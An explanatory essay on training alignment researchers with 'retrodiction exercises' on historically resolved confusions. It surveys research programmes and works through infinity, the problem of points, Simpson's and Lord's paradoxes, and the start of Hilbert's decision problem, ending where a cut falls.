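# Past confusions with known answers as training exercises for alignment researchers

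## What the exercise is and where the idea comes from

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people want. Iliad, an organisation that runs mathematical courses in the field, divides it into two challenges. The first is to choose a target, a picture of how an AI system should ideally behave, and the second is the technical one of making a real system match it. Much of the technical work resembles ordinary engineering, where a researcher trains a model, measures what it does and soon learns whether an idea worked. Another part is conceptual and deals with what words such as "goal", "optimization" or "agent" should mean for a machine. The people who work on this part often cannot yet state the question they want to answer.

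Learners doing this sort of conceptual work get no quick sign of whether they are right. A programmer's code crashes and a chess student loses games, but someone who proposes a new definition of "agent" gets, at best, objections from colleagues who are confused about the same thing. Nate Soares (2018), writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, conceded that for the time being people had to judge MIRI's progress mostly by abstract argument rather than demonstrations. Experience does not necessarily remove the uncertainty. The leader of Dovetail, a small research group, wrote in *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* that three years of research had produced no result, listed evidence for and against having the ability to do such work, and remained unsure.

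One proposed remedy is the retrodiction exercise. The learner works on a question that once confused a whole field, using only what people knew at the time, and then sees how the field resolved it. Because the answer is known, someone can mark the attempt.

### Deconfusion and framing

MIRI's name for the conceptual work is deconfusion. Soares describes it as work that lets people think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. His example is infinity. At the age of ten, he recalls, his thoughts about it were rearranged confusion, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were no better off. How can eight plus infinity still be infinity? What happens if we subtract infinity from both sides? (Eight turns out to equal zero.)

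In the late nineteenth century, Georg Cantor defined two collections as having the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over on either side. Suppose we add eight new objects to the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. We can pair the new objects with the numbers 1 to 8, the old 1 with 9, the old 2 with 10, and so on. Everything has a partner, so adding eight leaves the size unchanged. But removing an infinite collection from the whole numbers can leave nothing (if we remove them all), eight members (if we remove everything above eight) or infinitely many (if we remove the even numbers). "Infinity minus infinity" therefore has no single value, and the step that led to "eight equals zero" is invalid.

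By the age of twenty, Soares no longer had the confusion, because he had learned the concepts that Cantor and others worked out. He doesn't claim to match Cantor's talent. He says deconfusion can pass from one person to another. This is very useful for mathematics, but it makes a retrodiction exercise harder to run, because the exercise needs learners who don't yet know the concepts.

A problem's framing is the question, concepts and assumptions that somebody chooses before trying to solve it. Under the old framing of infinity, people treated it as a very large number and asked what arithmetic does to it. Cantor reframed the problem in terms of pairing, after which the puzzle about eight took a few lines to solve. Soares writes that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle", and he counts alignment among the problems that nobody has yet named precisely. For example, some of the difficulties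 seem to arise only once a system reasons about the real world. A hunter-gatherer who believes in forest spirits does this, even though much of their picture of it is false, but a chess program reasons only about a board. Soares could not say what the difference is, and he suspected that his own questions about it were confused.

The same is true across agent foundations, the branch of alignment research that looks for a mathematical account of what agents are and how they reason. According to *Deconfusion*, a page of Dovetail's research wiki, researchers in the field have strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable but have not managed to define them.

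Some people in the field think that skill at framing problems is becoming more valuable. *AFFINE a retrospective* (2026), by the organisers of the month-long alignment seminar AFFINE, argues that AI systems improve fastest at well-specified problems with a definite way to check the answer. If so, progress will come to depend on people who can find the right question and state it clearly. This is a forecast by people who teach the skill, but it explains why someone would train framing separately from mathematics or programming.

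### The exercise, step by step

The full exercise has six steps. Infinity can serve as the example throughout.

1. **Choose a case.** The organiser picks a confusion that a field once had and later ended to its own satisfaction. Soares lists several in a footnote, among them Cauchy's overhaul of real analysis and the slow acceptance of complex numbers, though he does not suggest using them as exercises. Here the case is how to compare the sizes of infinite collections.
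2. **Write the case text.** This is the problem as the learner will read it. It covers the state of knowledge before the resolution, including whatever pulled people in opposite directions, and it leaves out all later vocabulary. A text on infinity might give the puzzle that Galileo published in 1638. The square numbers seem fewer than the whole numbers, since most whole numbers are not squares. Yet every whole number has exactly one square, so the two collections match one for one. The word "countable" could not appear.
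3. **Attempt.** The learner works on the case and commits the result to writing. The result should say what the question ought to be, what its terms ought to mean and what follows from that choice.
4. **Mark.** Someone who holds the answer key, an account of the resolution, compares the attempt with it. For infinity, the marker might check whether the learner noticed that "fewer" has two meanings here (being only a part of the other collection, and failing to pair off with it), and whether the learner then chose one and lived with the consequences.
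5. **Reveal.** The learner reads the resolution.
6. **Review.** The learner looks for the point at which the attempt and the resolution parted, perhaps an assumption that never came into question, and decides what to do differently next time.

Marking comes before the reveal so that the learner cannot reread a vague sentence of their own as the right answer.

In a textbook exercise on the same material, the student would be given Cantor's definition and have to prove that the squares and the whole numbers have the same size. That is good practice in using a concept, but Cantor has already done the framing. In a retrodiction exercise, the researcher has to find the definition without being given it.

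The learner's confusion also differs from the field's. A student who has never met Cantor's definition is, in one sense, merely ignorant, and could look it up in ten minutes, which mathematicians in 1700 could not do. The exercise has the student put off looking it up, and uses their ignorance as a substitute for the confusion of 1700. The substitute is imperfect even when the student knows nothing of the answer, because they know that an answer exists and that somebody thought the problem suitable for a class.

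The exercise is based on the claim that practice on resolved confusions makes a person better at framing unresolved ones. For this to be true, the answer must stay hidden from the learner until the attempt is over. The attempt must teach something that reading about Cantor would not, and the marker must be able to recognise a good framing even when it differs from the historical one. Whatever the learner gains from working on infinity or probability must also carry over to questions about machines. There appears to be no controlled trial of the exercise with alignment researchers, and most of the evidence on these points is indirect and comes from education and psychology.

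### Two stories about rediscovering physics

An early statement of the idea comes from fiction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote short stories set in a future where secret societies guard scientific knowledge and teach it only to initiates. In one of them, *The Failures of Eld Science* (2008), a teacher named Jeffreyssai asks five students why twentieth-century physicists ("Eld" scientists, to them) went more than thirty years without seeing their error about quantum mechanics. He has an answer in mind but lets them guess first. After a student named Brennan makes two guesses, Jeffreyssai tells him which was closer and then gives the answer, which is that the old scientists thought it acceptable to take thirty years over a problem. He leaves a further flaw for the students to find by the next day.

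Before the lesson ends, Brennan has to offer another explanation, which makes the case for retrodiction exercises. He argues that the old scientists had trained for the wrong task. They published every major solution immediately, so truly confusing problems were rare and nobody could practice on one after it was solved. With luck, a scientist might resolve one major confusion in a lifetime. The scientists who faced quantum theory were therefore amateurs at resolving such confusions, however intelligent they were, and they may have seized on unsatisfactory answers because they were used to a neat, agreed body of knowledge.

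In Yudkowsky's invented world, secrecy lets students rediscover laws they have never heard of. One commenter on the story replied that in real life most of us have already seen too many answers, and that perhaps the training should start with six-year-olds. Another suggestion was practising on made-up worlds, as in Zendo, a game in which players infer a hidden rule from examples, though there were doubts about whether this would work as well.

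In the sequel, Yudkowsky's *Class Project* (2008), Jeffreyssai gives the same five students one month to produce the correct theory of quantum gravity. The students have reason to think their teacher can check the result, but real physicists have no agreed theory of quantum gravity, so neither the author nor the reader has an answer key. The story ends with the students trading first ideas, and Brennan impresses the others by asking why the "energy" in quantum mechanics should be the same quantity as the "energy" in general relativity. Commenters with some physics replied that this was no mystery, because both theories already derive energy in the same way, from how a system changes under a shift in time. Yudkowsky had added a disclaimer that he was no physicist. An idea that reads as a brilliant reframing may be old news or a mistake, and an author without an answer key has nothing to check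 it against.

In *Class Project*, another student, Taji, draws conclusions about the solution merely from the fact that a teacher set the problem. If it is solvable in a month, he says, the answer must be elegant, and every approach the old scientists tried must be a dead end. Real learners could do the same with any historical case.

Did anyone try it? Four years later, readers on LessWrong, the web forum that hosts the stories, argued about this under *[SEQ RERUN] Class Project*. One wanted to found a community that would do research in the spirit of the story. Another objected that there was still no experimental evidence that the approach helped with fundamental research, and got the reply that nobody had run an experiment. Others thought it a mistake to read a work of fiction as a testable model at all. The stories are best taken as a source of the idea, and they offer no evidence that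 it works. (Yudkowsky also set his readers free will as a practice problem, in essays rather than fiction.)

### Fixed-point exercises

Ten years after the stories, in November 2018, MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant posted exercises on LessWrong that real people could do. The index page *Fixed Point Theorems* dates the introduction to November 17 and the closing discussion to November 24. People had been asking Garrabrant what mathematics to study for agent foundations, and part of his answer was to learn enough to understand all the fixed-point theorems. A fixed point of a function is an input that the function returns unchanged. Garrabrant thought the exercises were good preparation, but he did not present them as alignment problems.

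The exercise set on diagonalisation, for example, starts from Cantor's proof that no list can contain all the real numbers and has the learner reuse the technique in a more general setting. Suppose that g assigns to each member s of a set S a function g(s) from S to another set T, and that f is a function from T to itself. Define a function h from S to T by h(s) = f(g(s)(s)). If h is one of the functions that g assigns, say h = g(x), then g(x)(x) = h(x) = f(g(x)(x)), so g(x)(x) is a fixed point of f. Therefore, if some f has no fixed point, g doesn't assign every function from S to T. When T contains only "true" and "false" and f swaps them, this gives Cantor's theorem that a set always has more subsets than members.

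Later problems apply the same argument to computing, where it shows that no program can decide for every program whether it will halt, and to logic, where it leads to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and to theorems of Löb and Tarski. In the last problem, the learner considers how the earlier ones are related.

These exercises already contain much of the retrodiction exercise. The results are known, the learner tries first, and another person can check the proofs. Garrabrant told commenters to hide their solutions behind spoiler tags. He put his own account of the common pattern in a separate post, *Fixed Point Discussion*, which opens with a warning that reading it first will significantly reduce the value of the exercises. In that post he explains that the diagonal results all involve giving a function its own code as input, and that a theorem of Lawvere covers them all. He also shows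 where MIRI used fixed-point theorems in its research, for example in constructing logical inductors, a formal model of uncertain reasoning about mathematics.

The exercises leave out the framing. The learner proves that no program decides halting, but someone else has already defined what a program is and chosen halting as the question. The exception is the final problem, where the learner is given several results and has to find the idea that unites them. This makes it closer to a retrodiction exercise than any of the earlier proofs. Garrabrant expected the exercises to carry over because people would meet the same mathematics again in MIRI's papers, which is a more modest hope than making them better at framing in general.

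### Wentworth's workshops

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made nearly the opposite choice. In late 2022 he taught a stream of SERI MATS, a programme that trains newcomers under established alignment researchers. His participants met online four days a week for six weeks, usually for about an hour a day.

One session in the fourth week was about boundaries, meaning whatever separates an agent from its surroundings. Participants read an essay on why the concept would be useful, then had about ten minutes in groups of two or three to write a mathematical definition. The definition had to be formal and precise, assume as little as possible, and have the properties that made the concept useful. The groups compared results, and then everyone tried to sharpen one group's definition or find mistakes in it. Their idea of a boundary turned out to depend on power or control, so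 they defined that too. Next they asked what the definition implied for "boxed" AI, a system that acts on the world only through approved channels. Finally, they asked what would go wrong if someone relied heavily on the definition.

This gives participants practice in framing an open problem, but there is no answer key because the field has no accepted definition of a boundary. Participants could find out that a definition failed, and they agreed that none of theirs was the final one, but they had no way to tell how far they were from a good one or whether another group's start was more promising than their own.

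Wentworth later thought that many of the sessions had needed more time. He was most critical of a workshop on conjectures, in which participants were supposed to turn an intuitive claim into a mathematical statement and prove it. Many of them only formalized a concept, without saying what should follow from it, so they had no claim to prove. An exercise based on a historical case could easily catch this failure, since the value of a definition such as Cantor's lay in what it allowed people to prove.

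The workshops did include tasks with a definite outcome. In the first week, groups predicted where a metal ball would land after rolling off a ramp, then watched it fall. (Puzzles from the textbook *Thinking Physics*, which others on LessWrong have used for practice, give similarly quick feedback.) The workshops also had an optional assignment to read original papers by Shannon, Turing or Einstein, but its purpose was to study how they wrote.

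### Current practice

There appears to be no published account of an alignment programme, including MATS, running the full exercise in 2025 or 2026. Some programmes may well have run it without writing it up. Still, three organisations close to this kind of research have described their teaching in some detail, and none describes a retrodiction exercise.

Iliad's month-long Intensive is the most mathematical. Its April 2026 cohort had 16 people, chosen from 40 applicants, and covered about one topic a day. According to Iliad, the sessions consist of lectures, reading, discussion, mathematics exercises and coding. The course materials include exercises with solutions, and the day on agent foundations covers Löb's theorem, so part of the course closely resembles Garrabrant's problem sets. Students reportedly liked the exercises.

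A retrodiction exercise has to take its cases from outside alignment, because a marker cannot use an answer key that the field still disputes. Iliad's materials also include an example of such a dispute, an argument about coherence. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will accept a cycle of trades that leaves it worse off, so, the argument goes, any agent that reliably avoids such losses must behave as if it were maximising some consistent measure of value. A reader objected, in a comment on Iliad's release of the materials, that this last step had been in dispute for some time and that the critics had mostly won.

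During Dovetail's earlier fellowship, participants wrote explainers of existing results, read papers together and pursued their own projects. Dovetail's leader found that it takes about three months to bring a newcomer up to speed. The fellowships that Dovetail (2025) and Dovetail (2026) advertised last ten weeks and focus on graduate-level mathematics.

AFFINE has the most similar aim. It brought thirty participants to a country house near Prague for a month in spring 2026, with frame-finding as an explicit focus. The original announcement, *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)*, describes a method in which participants read about a topic, think and talk about it, and then teach it to each other. Halfway through, one attendee reports, the organisers called everyone together and told them to stop producing so much presentable output. Participants later rated the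 seminar's effect on their understanding of the alignment problem at 8.6 out of 10. This rating measures how they felt about the month. The organisers wanted participants to feel free to think about the whole problem without worrying about output, and they say they cannot measure that. AFFINE has scheduled a second seminar for January. The plans in the retrospective include more unscheduled time at the whiteboard and workshops on "builder-breaker", in which one person proposes a solution and another tries to break it, but no problems with known answers.

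## Two cases with a numerical answer: dividing the stakes and Simpson's paradox

Confusions with a numerical answer make convenient first exercises, because the learner and the marker can at least agree on whether the number is right. Two examples are dividing the stakes, from probability, and Simpson's paradox, from causal inference. In both, the calculation takes a few minutes once someone has framed the problem properly, but capable people went without that framing for about 160 years in the first case and most of a century in the second.

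### The problem of points

Two players, Ada and Ben, each put 32 coins into a pot. Each is equally likely to win any round, and the first to win three rounds takes all 64 coins. They have to stop when Ada has won two rounds and Ben has won one. How should they divide the pot?

This is the problem of points. A case text could place the learner in about 1650, by which time three Italian mathematicians had published different rules for it. In *Summa de arithmetica geometria proportioni et proportionalita* (1494), Luca Pacioli described a ballgame played to 60, with 10 points per goal and 10 ducats at stake. The game stops at 50 to 20, and he divided the stakes in that ratio. He compared the players to partners in a trading company, who share the profits in proportion to what each put in. Under this rule Ada gets two-thirds of the pot, about 42.7 coins, and Ben gets about 21.3.

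Niccolò Tartaglia pointed out in *La prima parte del general trattato di numeri, et misure* (1556) that the trading-company rule breaks down early in a game. If one side has scored a single goal and the other none, the scorer takes the whole stake, despite needing five more goals. The rule still has some appeal, because the rounds already won are all that has happened so far and it seems fair to pay people for what they have achieved. Under Tartaglia's own rule, the leader keeps their stake and also takes a fraction of the opponent's, equal to the lead divided by the length of the game. Ada leads by one round in a game of three, so she takes a third of Ben's 32 coins and again gets 42.7. Tartaglia's rule removes the absurd result, but Ada would get the same amount at 1–0, when she still needs two rounds, as at 2–1, when she needs only one.

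Tartaglia had little faith in his rule. He thought the question was for a judge to settle rather than a matter of calculation, and that people would find reasons to dispute any division. A learner could easily stop there too and conclude that "fair" is a matter of opinion.

Girolamo Cardano had already come closer in *Practica arithmetice et mensurandi singularis* (1539). He considered a game to 19 that stops at 18 to 9. Pacioli's rule gives the leader only two-thirds of the pot, although the leader needs one more win and the opponent needs ten. Cardano concluded that the division should depend only on how many rounds each player still needs. He gave a weight of 1 to needing one round, 1 + 2 = 3 to needing two and 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 to needing three, and divided the pot in inverse proportion to the weights. Ada needs one round and Ben needs two, so she gets three parts to his one, or 48 coins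 to 16.

This answer is right, but the weights are wrong. Cardano reasoned that someone who must win three rounds in a row, against an opponent who needs just one, should stand to gain six times their stake. The correct figure is seven, because the chance of winning three even rounds in a row is one in eight. For four rounds, Cardano gave 10 instead of 15. He applied this figure to a poor man who visits a rich man every day and stakes one gold coin, doubling up until he loses or has won four times. Cardano concluded that the poor man would be 182 coins richer after a year. The game is actually fair, because the poor man has one chance in sixteen of gaining 15 coins and fifteen chances in sixteen of losing one.

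### The answer of 1654

The Chevalier de Méré, a gambler, put the problem of dividing the stakes to Blaise Pascal, who exchanged letters about it with Pierre de Fermat. In the letters, translated in *Fermat and Pascal on Probability*, they reach the same division by two methods.

Fermat's method is to list the rounds that the players have not yet played. At 2–1, two more rounds are certain to settle the match, and they can go in four equally likely ways:

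- Ada wins both.
- Ada wins, then Ben.
- Ben wins, then Ada.
- Ben wins both.

Ada reaches three wins before Ben in every case except the last, so she should get three-quarters of the pot, or 48 coins, and Ben should get 16.

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Suppose Ada still needs *a* rounds and Ben needs *b*. Then *n* = *a* + *b* − 1 further rounds will certainly produce a winner, and they can go in 2ⁿ ways. Ada wins the match whenever she wins at least *a* of them. If C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* rounds she wins, then

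Ada's share = [C(*n*, *a*) + C(*n*, *a* + 1) + … + C(*n*, *n*)] / 2ⁿ.

At 2–1, *a* is 1, *b* is 2 and *n* is 2, so the share is (2 + 1)/4. At 1–0, *a* is 2, *b* is 3 and *n* is 4, so the share is (6 + 4 + 1)/16, or 44 coins out of 64.

Pascal found the listing laborious and worked backwards instead. At 2–1, he has the leader argue that 32 coins are already his, since he takes all 64 if he wins the next round and takes back his own 32 if he loses and the score is level. The other 32 depend on an even chance, so the players should split them, which gives the leader 48. At 2–0, the next round will leave the leader with either 64 coins or a position worth 48, so he should get 56. At 1–0, it will leave him with a position worth either 56 or 32, so he should get 44.

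Pascal's argument also answers Tartaglia's doubt about whether there is anything to calculate. Pascal assumes only that players may keep what they are certain to receive and that players with even chances should get equal shares. Ada and Ben had already accepted the second assumption when they put equal stakes on an even contest.

The table gives the number of coins, out of 64, that the leader receives under each rule.

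| Rule | At 1–0 | At 2–0 | At 2–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacioli | 64 | 64 | 42.7 |
| Cardano | 42.7 | 54.9 | 48 |
| Tartaglia | 42.7 | 53.3 | 42.7 |
| Fermat and Pascal | 44 | 56 | 48 |

Cardano's rule and the correct one give the same answer at 2–1, so an organiser who asked only about that score could not tell which rule someone had used. Asking about all three scores would distinguish them, however the answers are marked.

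The new framing was to divide the stakes by how the game could still go instead of by the rounds already won. A score of 2–1 in a game to three and a score of 9–8 in a game to ten now call for the same division, because in both the leader needs one more round and the other player needs two. Cardano had already seen that only the missing rounds matter, but he guessed at how hard they would be to win instead of counting the ways they could go.

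### Roberval's objection

In *Correspondence on the Problem of Points*, a second translation of the letters, Pascal and Fermat also discuss an objection from Pascal's colleague Gilles de Roberval. If Ada wins the next round, the match is over, so Roberval suspected a fallacy in making a fair division depend on another round that nobody would play.

Pascal replied that the players could agree to play the extra rounds without changing anybody's prospects. Once Ada has three wins, Ben cannot reach three in the remaining rounds, so she loses nothing by carrying on. Roberval admitted that the division is correct if the players have to finish all the rounds. Since the two arrangements are worth the same to each player, the division is also correct when they stop early.

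Roberval's worry is worth putting to a learner because it is close to a natural mistake, which is to count only the ways in which the match could really end. Ada wins at once, or Ben wins and then Ada, or Ben wins twice. Ada takes the match in two of these three endings, which suggests that she should have 42.7 coins, as Pacioli said. But the endings are not equally likely. The first has a chance of one-half, and the others have a chance of one-quarter each. The imaginary round splits the first ending into two, so that all the cases are equally likely and we can count them. Fermat explained the round in much the same way, as a means of bringing the fractions to a common denominator.

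Pascal had trouble with three players. Suppose Ada needs one more round, and Ben and Carl need two each. Three more rounds are enough to settle the match, and they can go 27 ways. In some of these, two players reach their totals, as when Ada wins the first round and Ben the next two. Pascal thought Fermat's method would have to split the pot in such cases, giving Ada 16 parts out of 27 and the others 5½ each. His own backward method gave 17, 5 and 5, so he told Fermat that counting combinations was reliable for two players only by accident.

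Fermat answered that the order of the rounds matters, because once Ada has won, nothing Ben does afterwards can change the result. The method then gives 17, 5 and 5 as well. To satisfy Roberval, Fermat also calculated Ada's share without imaginary rounds. She wins at the first round with chance 1/3, at the second with chance 2/9 and at the third with chance 2/27, which add up to 17/27. Pascal wrote back that he was perfectly satisfied.

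Pascal and Fermat had no known answer to check against, so they checked that two methods with little in common gave the same numbers. When the numbers seemed to differ, they looked for the reason. A learner can do the same before seeing the answer. The three-player version is a good test of whether the learner understands the method or has only found a rule that works for two players.

### Simpson's paradox

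In the second case, which comes from medicine, the hard part is deciding what a correct calculation means. The following figures on two treatments for kidney stones are a standard teaching example.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 cured (93%) | 234 of 270 cured (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 cured (73%) | 55 of 80 cured (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 cured (78%) | 289 of 350 cured (83%) |

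Treatment A had a higher cure rate than B for both small and large stones, but B had a higher rate overall. This happened because large stones are harder to cure, and 263 of A's 350 patients had them, compared with 80 of B's 350. The overall rates therefore compare mostly hard cases treated with A to mostly easy cases treated with B.

If we choose a new patient's treatment directly from the table, we pick A for a patient with a small stone, A for a patient with a large stone, and B for a patient whose stone nobody has measured. This cannot be right, since the unmeasured stone is either small or large.

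Statisticians knew about this kind of pattern long before they could explain what to do about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021), Karl Pearson described it in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903, though it is named after Edward Simpson, who wrote about it in 1951. In Simpson's data on 52 patients, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recovered. But the recovery rate was higher with treatment among both men (about 61% versus 57%) and women (about 44% versus 40%).

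Simpson thought that a treatment that helps both men and women could hardly be worthless. But he also described a pack of playing cards for which the combined table gave the sensible answer and the separate tables were misleading. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, recounts that this observation went unnoticed for thirty years, until Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick took it up in 1981. They showed that the same numbers could justify opposite decisions, depending on what they described. They considered a causal explanation but rejected it because the concept of causation did not seem well defined.

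A case text could stop in 1981, with the two stories and no accepted way to choose between the tables. A learner might then blame small samples, trust the finer breakdown every time, or, if more sophisticated, look for a statistical test that picks out the correct table. Small samples can't be the cause, because the reversal remains if we multiply every number in the kidney-stone table by a thousand. Trusting the finer breakdown gives the right answer for kidney stones but the wrong one for Simpson's cards. A statistical test can't work because it would give the same answer for both of Lindley and Novick's stories, which have the same numbers but need different tables.

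### Seeing and doing

To resolve the paradox, Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, distinguishes the cure rate among patients who *happened to get* treatment A from the cure rate we would see if we *gave* A to everyone. The table does not express this distinction. Pearl writes the first rate as P(cure | A), the usual statistical notation, and the second as P(cure | do(A)). They differ here because patients who received A were more likely to have large stones.

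Stone size affects both the choice of treatment and the chance of a cure. It is a confounder, meaning that it produces an association between treatment and cure that the treatment did not cause. If it is the only confounder, we can remove its influence with the adjustment formula:

P(cure | do(A)) = P(cure | A, small) × P(small) + P(cure | A, large) × P(large).

More generally, for a treatment X, an outcome Y and a confounder with values *z*, P(Y | do(X)) is the sum over all *z* of P(Y | X, *z*) × P(*z*). This formula weights each group's rate by the group's share of all patients, while an ordinary overall rate weights it by the group's share of the patients who received that treatment.

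Of the 700 patients, 357 (51%) had small stones and 343 (49%) had large ones. For treatment A, this gives 93.1% × 0.51 + 73.0% × 0.49, or about 83%. For B it gives 86.7% × 0.51 + 68.8% × 0.49, or about 78%. Treatment A is better, and a doctor should prefer it even for a patient whose stone nobody has measured. (It is a coincidence that the adjusted rates are so close to the unadjusted ones with the treatments swapped.)

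Now suppose we keep every number in the table and change only the labels. Doctors assign 700 patients to A or B at random. Afterwards they measure each patient's blood pressure, and the rows now stand for normal and high pressure instead of small and large stones. Under A, 263 of 350 patients end up with high blood pressure, compared with 80 of 350 under B, and high blood pressure makes recovery less likely.

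In this story, treatment A raises patients' blood pressure. If we compare only patients with the same blood pressure, we leave out one of the ways A harms them. The overall rates of 78% and 83% reflect the full effect, so we don't need to adjust them, and B is the better treatment. Blood pressure is a mediator here, a variable through which the treatment acts.

So the same table supports A in one story and B in the other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this holds for any amount of data, since a mediator can produce any figures that a confounder can. The analyst has to know from some other source that treatment does not change the size a stone had beforehand but can change blood pressure afterwards. Statisticians found it hard even to write this kind of knowledge down. Pearl suggests that teachers try to express "treatment does not change gender" using conditional probabilities,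 which Lindley and Novick tried and failed to do.

Adjusting for everything that comes before the treatment and nothing that comes after it works in both stories, but a learner who takes this rule as the resolution will get some other cases wrong. Suppose a clinic records a fitness score before treatment. The score depends partly on wealth, which also affects who gets treatment A, and partly on underlying health, which also affects recovery. Wealth has no other influence on recovery, and health does not affect the choice of treatment. The plain comparison between A and B is then correct. But among patients with the same score, the wealthier ones will tend to be less healthy, because wealth accounts for more of their score. Adjusting for the score therefore creates a link between treatment and health that was not there before.

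Pearl's actual rule, the back-door criterion, covers this example as well. We draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and look for paths between treatment and outcome that begin with an arrow *into* the treatment. Such a path can carry an association that the treatment did not cause. We can adjust for a variable if the treatment does not affect it, directly or indirectly, and holding it fixed blocks all of these paths. Stone size meets both conditions. Blood pressure fails the first because the treatment affects it. The fitness score fails the second because holding it fixed opens a path that was otherwise blocked.

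Pearl also describes a way to check an answer that is close to a retrodiction exercise. A challenger writes a simulation in which a reversal occurs and tells the learner the story but not the numbers. The learner draws a diagram and says which table to believe. The challenger then runs a randomised trial on the simulated population and compares the result with the prediction. This tests the learner's judgement on as many new stories as the challenger writes. But the learner must already know how to use the diagrams, so the exercise is practice in using Pearl's framing and could only come after the reveal.

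### Whether the paradox is resolved

Pearl says that we can safely call Simpson's paradox "resolved". He requires a resolution to explain why people find the reversal so surprising, identify the situations in which it can occur, and prove which answer is correct when it does.

Pearl explains the surprise with a theorem. If an action makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup, and doesn't change the relative sizes of the subgroups, then it makes the outcome more likely in the whole population. A drug that is good for both men and women therefore cannot be bad for people in general, provided that it doesn't change anyone's sex. Pearl argues that people correctly sense this is impossible, and that the table shocks them because they read its percentages as effects. In a 2016 post on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, he wrote that he had been trying since 2000 to convince statisticians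 and philosophers that causal tools fully resolve the paradox.

Prasanta Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, disagree. They argue that the reversal is surprising even when no causation is involved. Suppose two bags hold large and small marbles, some red and some blue, and in each bag a higher share of the large marbles is red. When both bags are poured into a box, a higher share of the small marbles can be red. (The kidney-stone numbers give this result if the bags stand for stone sizes, the marble sizes for treatments, and red for cured.) The marbles receive no treatment, but most people would still be surprised. When these researchers asked university students whether an ordering that holds in two groups must also hold in the combined group, only 12% answered correctly. They conclude that the paradox comes from a mistake about ratios.

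Pearl answers this kind of argument by saying that people get used to arithmetical oddities after a few examples, whereas Simpson's paradox has fascinated experts for over a century. The marble example shows that an error about proportions can produce some surprise even when causation isn't involved. But as the encyclopedia points out, it doesn't show which error people make, and psychological experiments have not settled that question so far.

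Branden Fitelson offers another diagnosis that doesn't involve causes. "If you have a large stone, taking A improves your chances" is true in our table (73% against 69%). "Being a large-stone patient who takes A improves your chances" is false, because the other 437 patients did better, at 85%. Reversals can only happen with "if" statements, and Fitelson thinks people overlook the difference between the two kinds of statement.

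Bandyopadhyay and Fitelson disagree with Pearl about why the table looks paradoxical, but neither argument gives a doctor a reason to prefer treatment B for kidney stones. An answer key could therefore require the learner to say which table to use and why the numbers alone are not enough to choose it, while leaving open why people find the result surprising.

Dong, Cai and Zhao, in *Simpson’s Paradox Beyond Confounding*, dispute the idea that confounding accounts for every case. In a small sample, a reversal can come from chance associations unrelated to cause and effect. Aris Spanos argues that many famous examples involve a badly specified statistical model, so the observed frequencies don't reflect the underlying probabilities. The adjustment formula also depends on a diagram that somebody has to supply. If surgeons had also tended to choose A for frailer patients, and nobody had recorded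 this, the figures of 83% and 78% would both be wrong. Pearl accepts that in some situations neither the combined table nor the separate ones give the correct answer.

### Lord's paradox

A related puzzle shows how much can remain unsettled after the resolution. In 1967 the psychometrician Frederic Lord imagined a university that wants to know how its dining hall food affects students' weight, and whether the effect differs between men and women. The university weighs every student in September and again in June.

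Suppose that the men average 70 kg on both occasions and the women average 55 kg on both. One statistician compares the average gains, finds that both are zero, and reports no difference between the sexes. A colleague compares men and women who started at the same weight. Women who weigh 62 kg in September are heavy for women, so by June their average will have fallen towards 55 kg, say to 58.5 kg. Men who weigh 62 kg in September are light for men, so their average will have risen towards 70 kg, perhaps to 66 kg. Both statisticians have calculated correctly, but the colleague reports that men gain considerably more than women of the same initial weight.

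Pearl, in *Lord's Paradox Revisited*, observes that this is formally a version of Simpson's paradox, and easier to state because the clash does not depend on particular numbers. He also notes that it had attracted almost half a century of competing interpretations. A causal diagram helps. Sex affects September weight, which affects June weight, so September weight is a mediator, like blood pressure in the earlier story. The two statisticians answered different questions, because comparing average gains gives the whole effect of sex on weight gain, while comparing people of equal September weight gives only the part that does not run through September weight.

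The university, however, asked about the food. Every student ate in the same dining halls, so there is no group on a different diet to compare them with. Any answer therefore depends on an assumption about what the students would have weighed in June if they had eaten elsewhere. Their weights might have stayed the same, or heavy and light students might have drifted towards the average for their sex anyway, and the data fit either assumption. An organiser who used Lord's paradox as a case would have to decide which of these questions the answer key addresses and give the learner enough information in the case text to work that out.

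## Two cases where the answer was a definition: computability and information

The problem of points and Simpson's paradox both have answers a person can act on, such as a number of coins to hand over or a treatment to prescribe. Conceptual work in alignment rarely ends that way, because researchers are looking for a definition and no calculation will confirm that they have the right one. Two confusions of the early twentieth century ended in definitions. Logicians did not know what it meant for a problem to be solvable by a procedure, and engineers did not know what it meant to send information over an unreliable line. People judged the new definitions largely by what they could prove with them. Many participants in Wentworth's conjecture workshop never got as far as asking what a definition would let them prove.

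The logicians had a yes-or-no question to answer, and the engineers had a definite belief that turned out to be false. A learner who works on either case therefore starts with a sharper question than today's researchers in agent foundations usually have.

### Hilbert's decision problem

In 1928 the mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would take any formula of first-order logic and determine, in a finite number of steps, whether it is provable. First-order logic is the formal language of "and", "or", "not", "if", "every" and "some". In it we can prove "if every dog barks and Rex is a dog, then Rex barks", but not "Rex barks" on its own. This is the decision problem, often known by its German name, the *Entscheidungsproblem*. Hilbert had already asked in 1900 for a way to tell whether an equation has whole-number solutions, a question that *The Alan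 Turing Internet Scrapbook* describes as a precursor. (The answer to that one, which is no, came only in 1970.)

To answer "yes" to the decision problem, someone only has to produce a procedure. Other people can try it out, and they can recognise it as a procedure without a general definition of the word. For formulas without "every" or "some", for example, we can list every combination of true and false for the basic parts and check the whole formula in each case. Ten parts give 1,024 cases, so the checking is tedious, but it is clearly a procedure.

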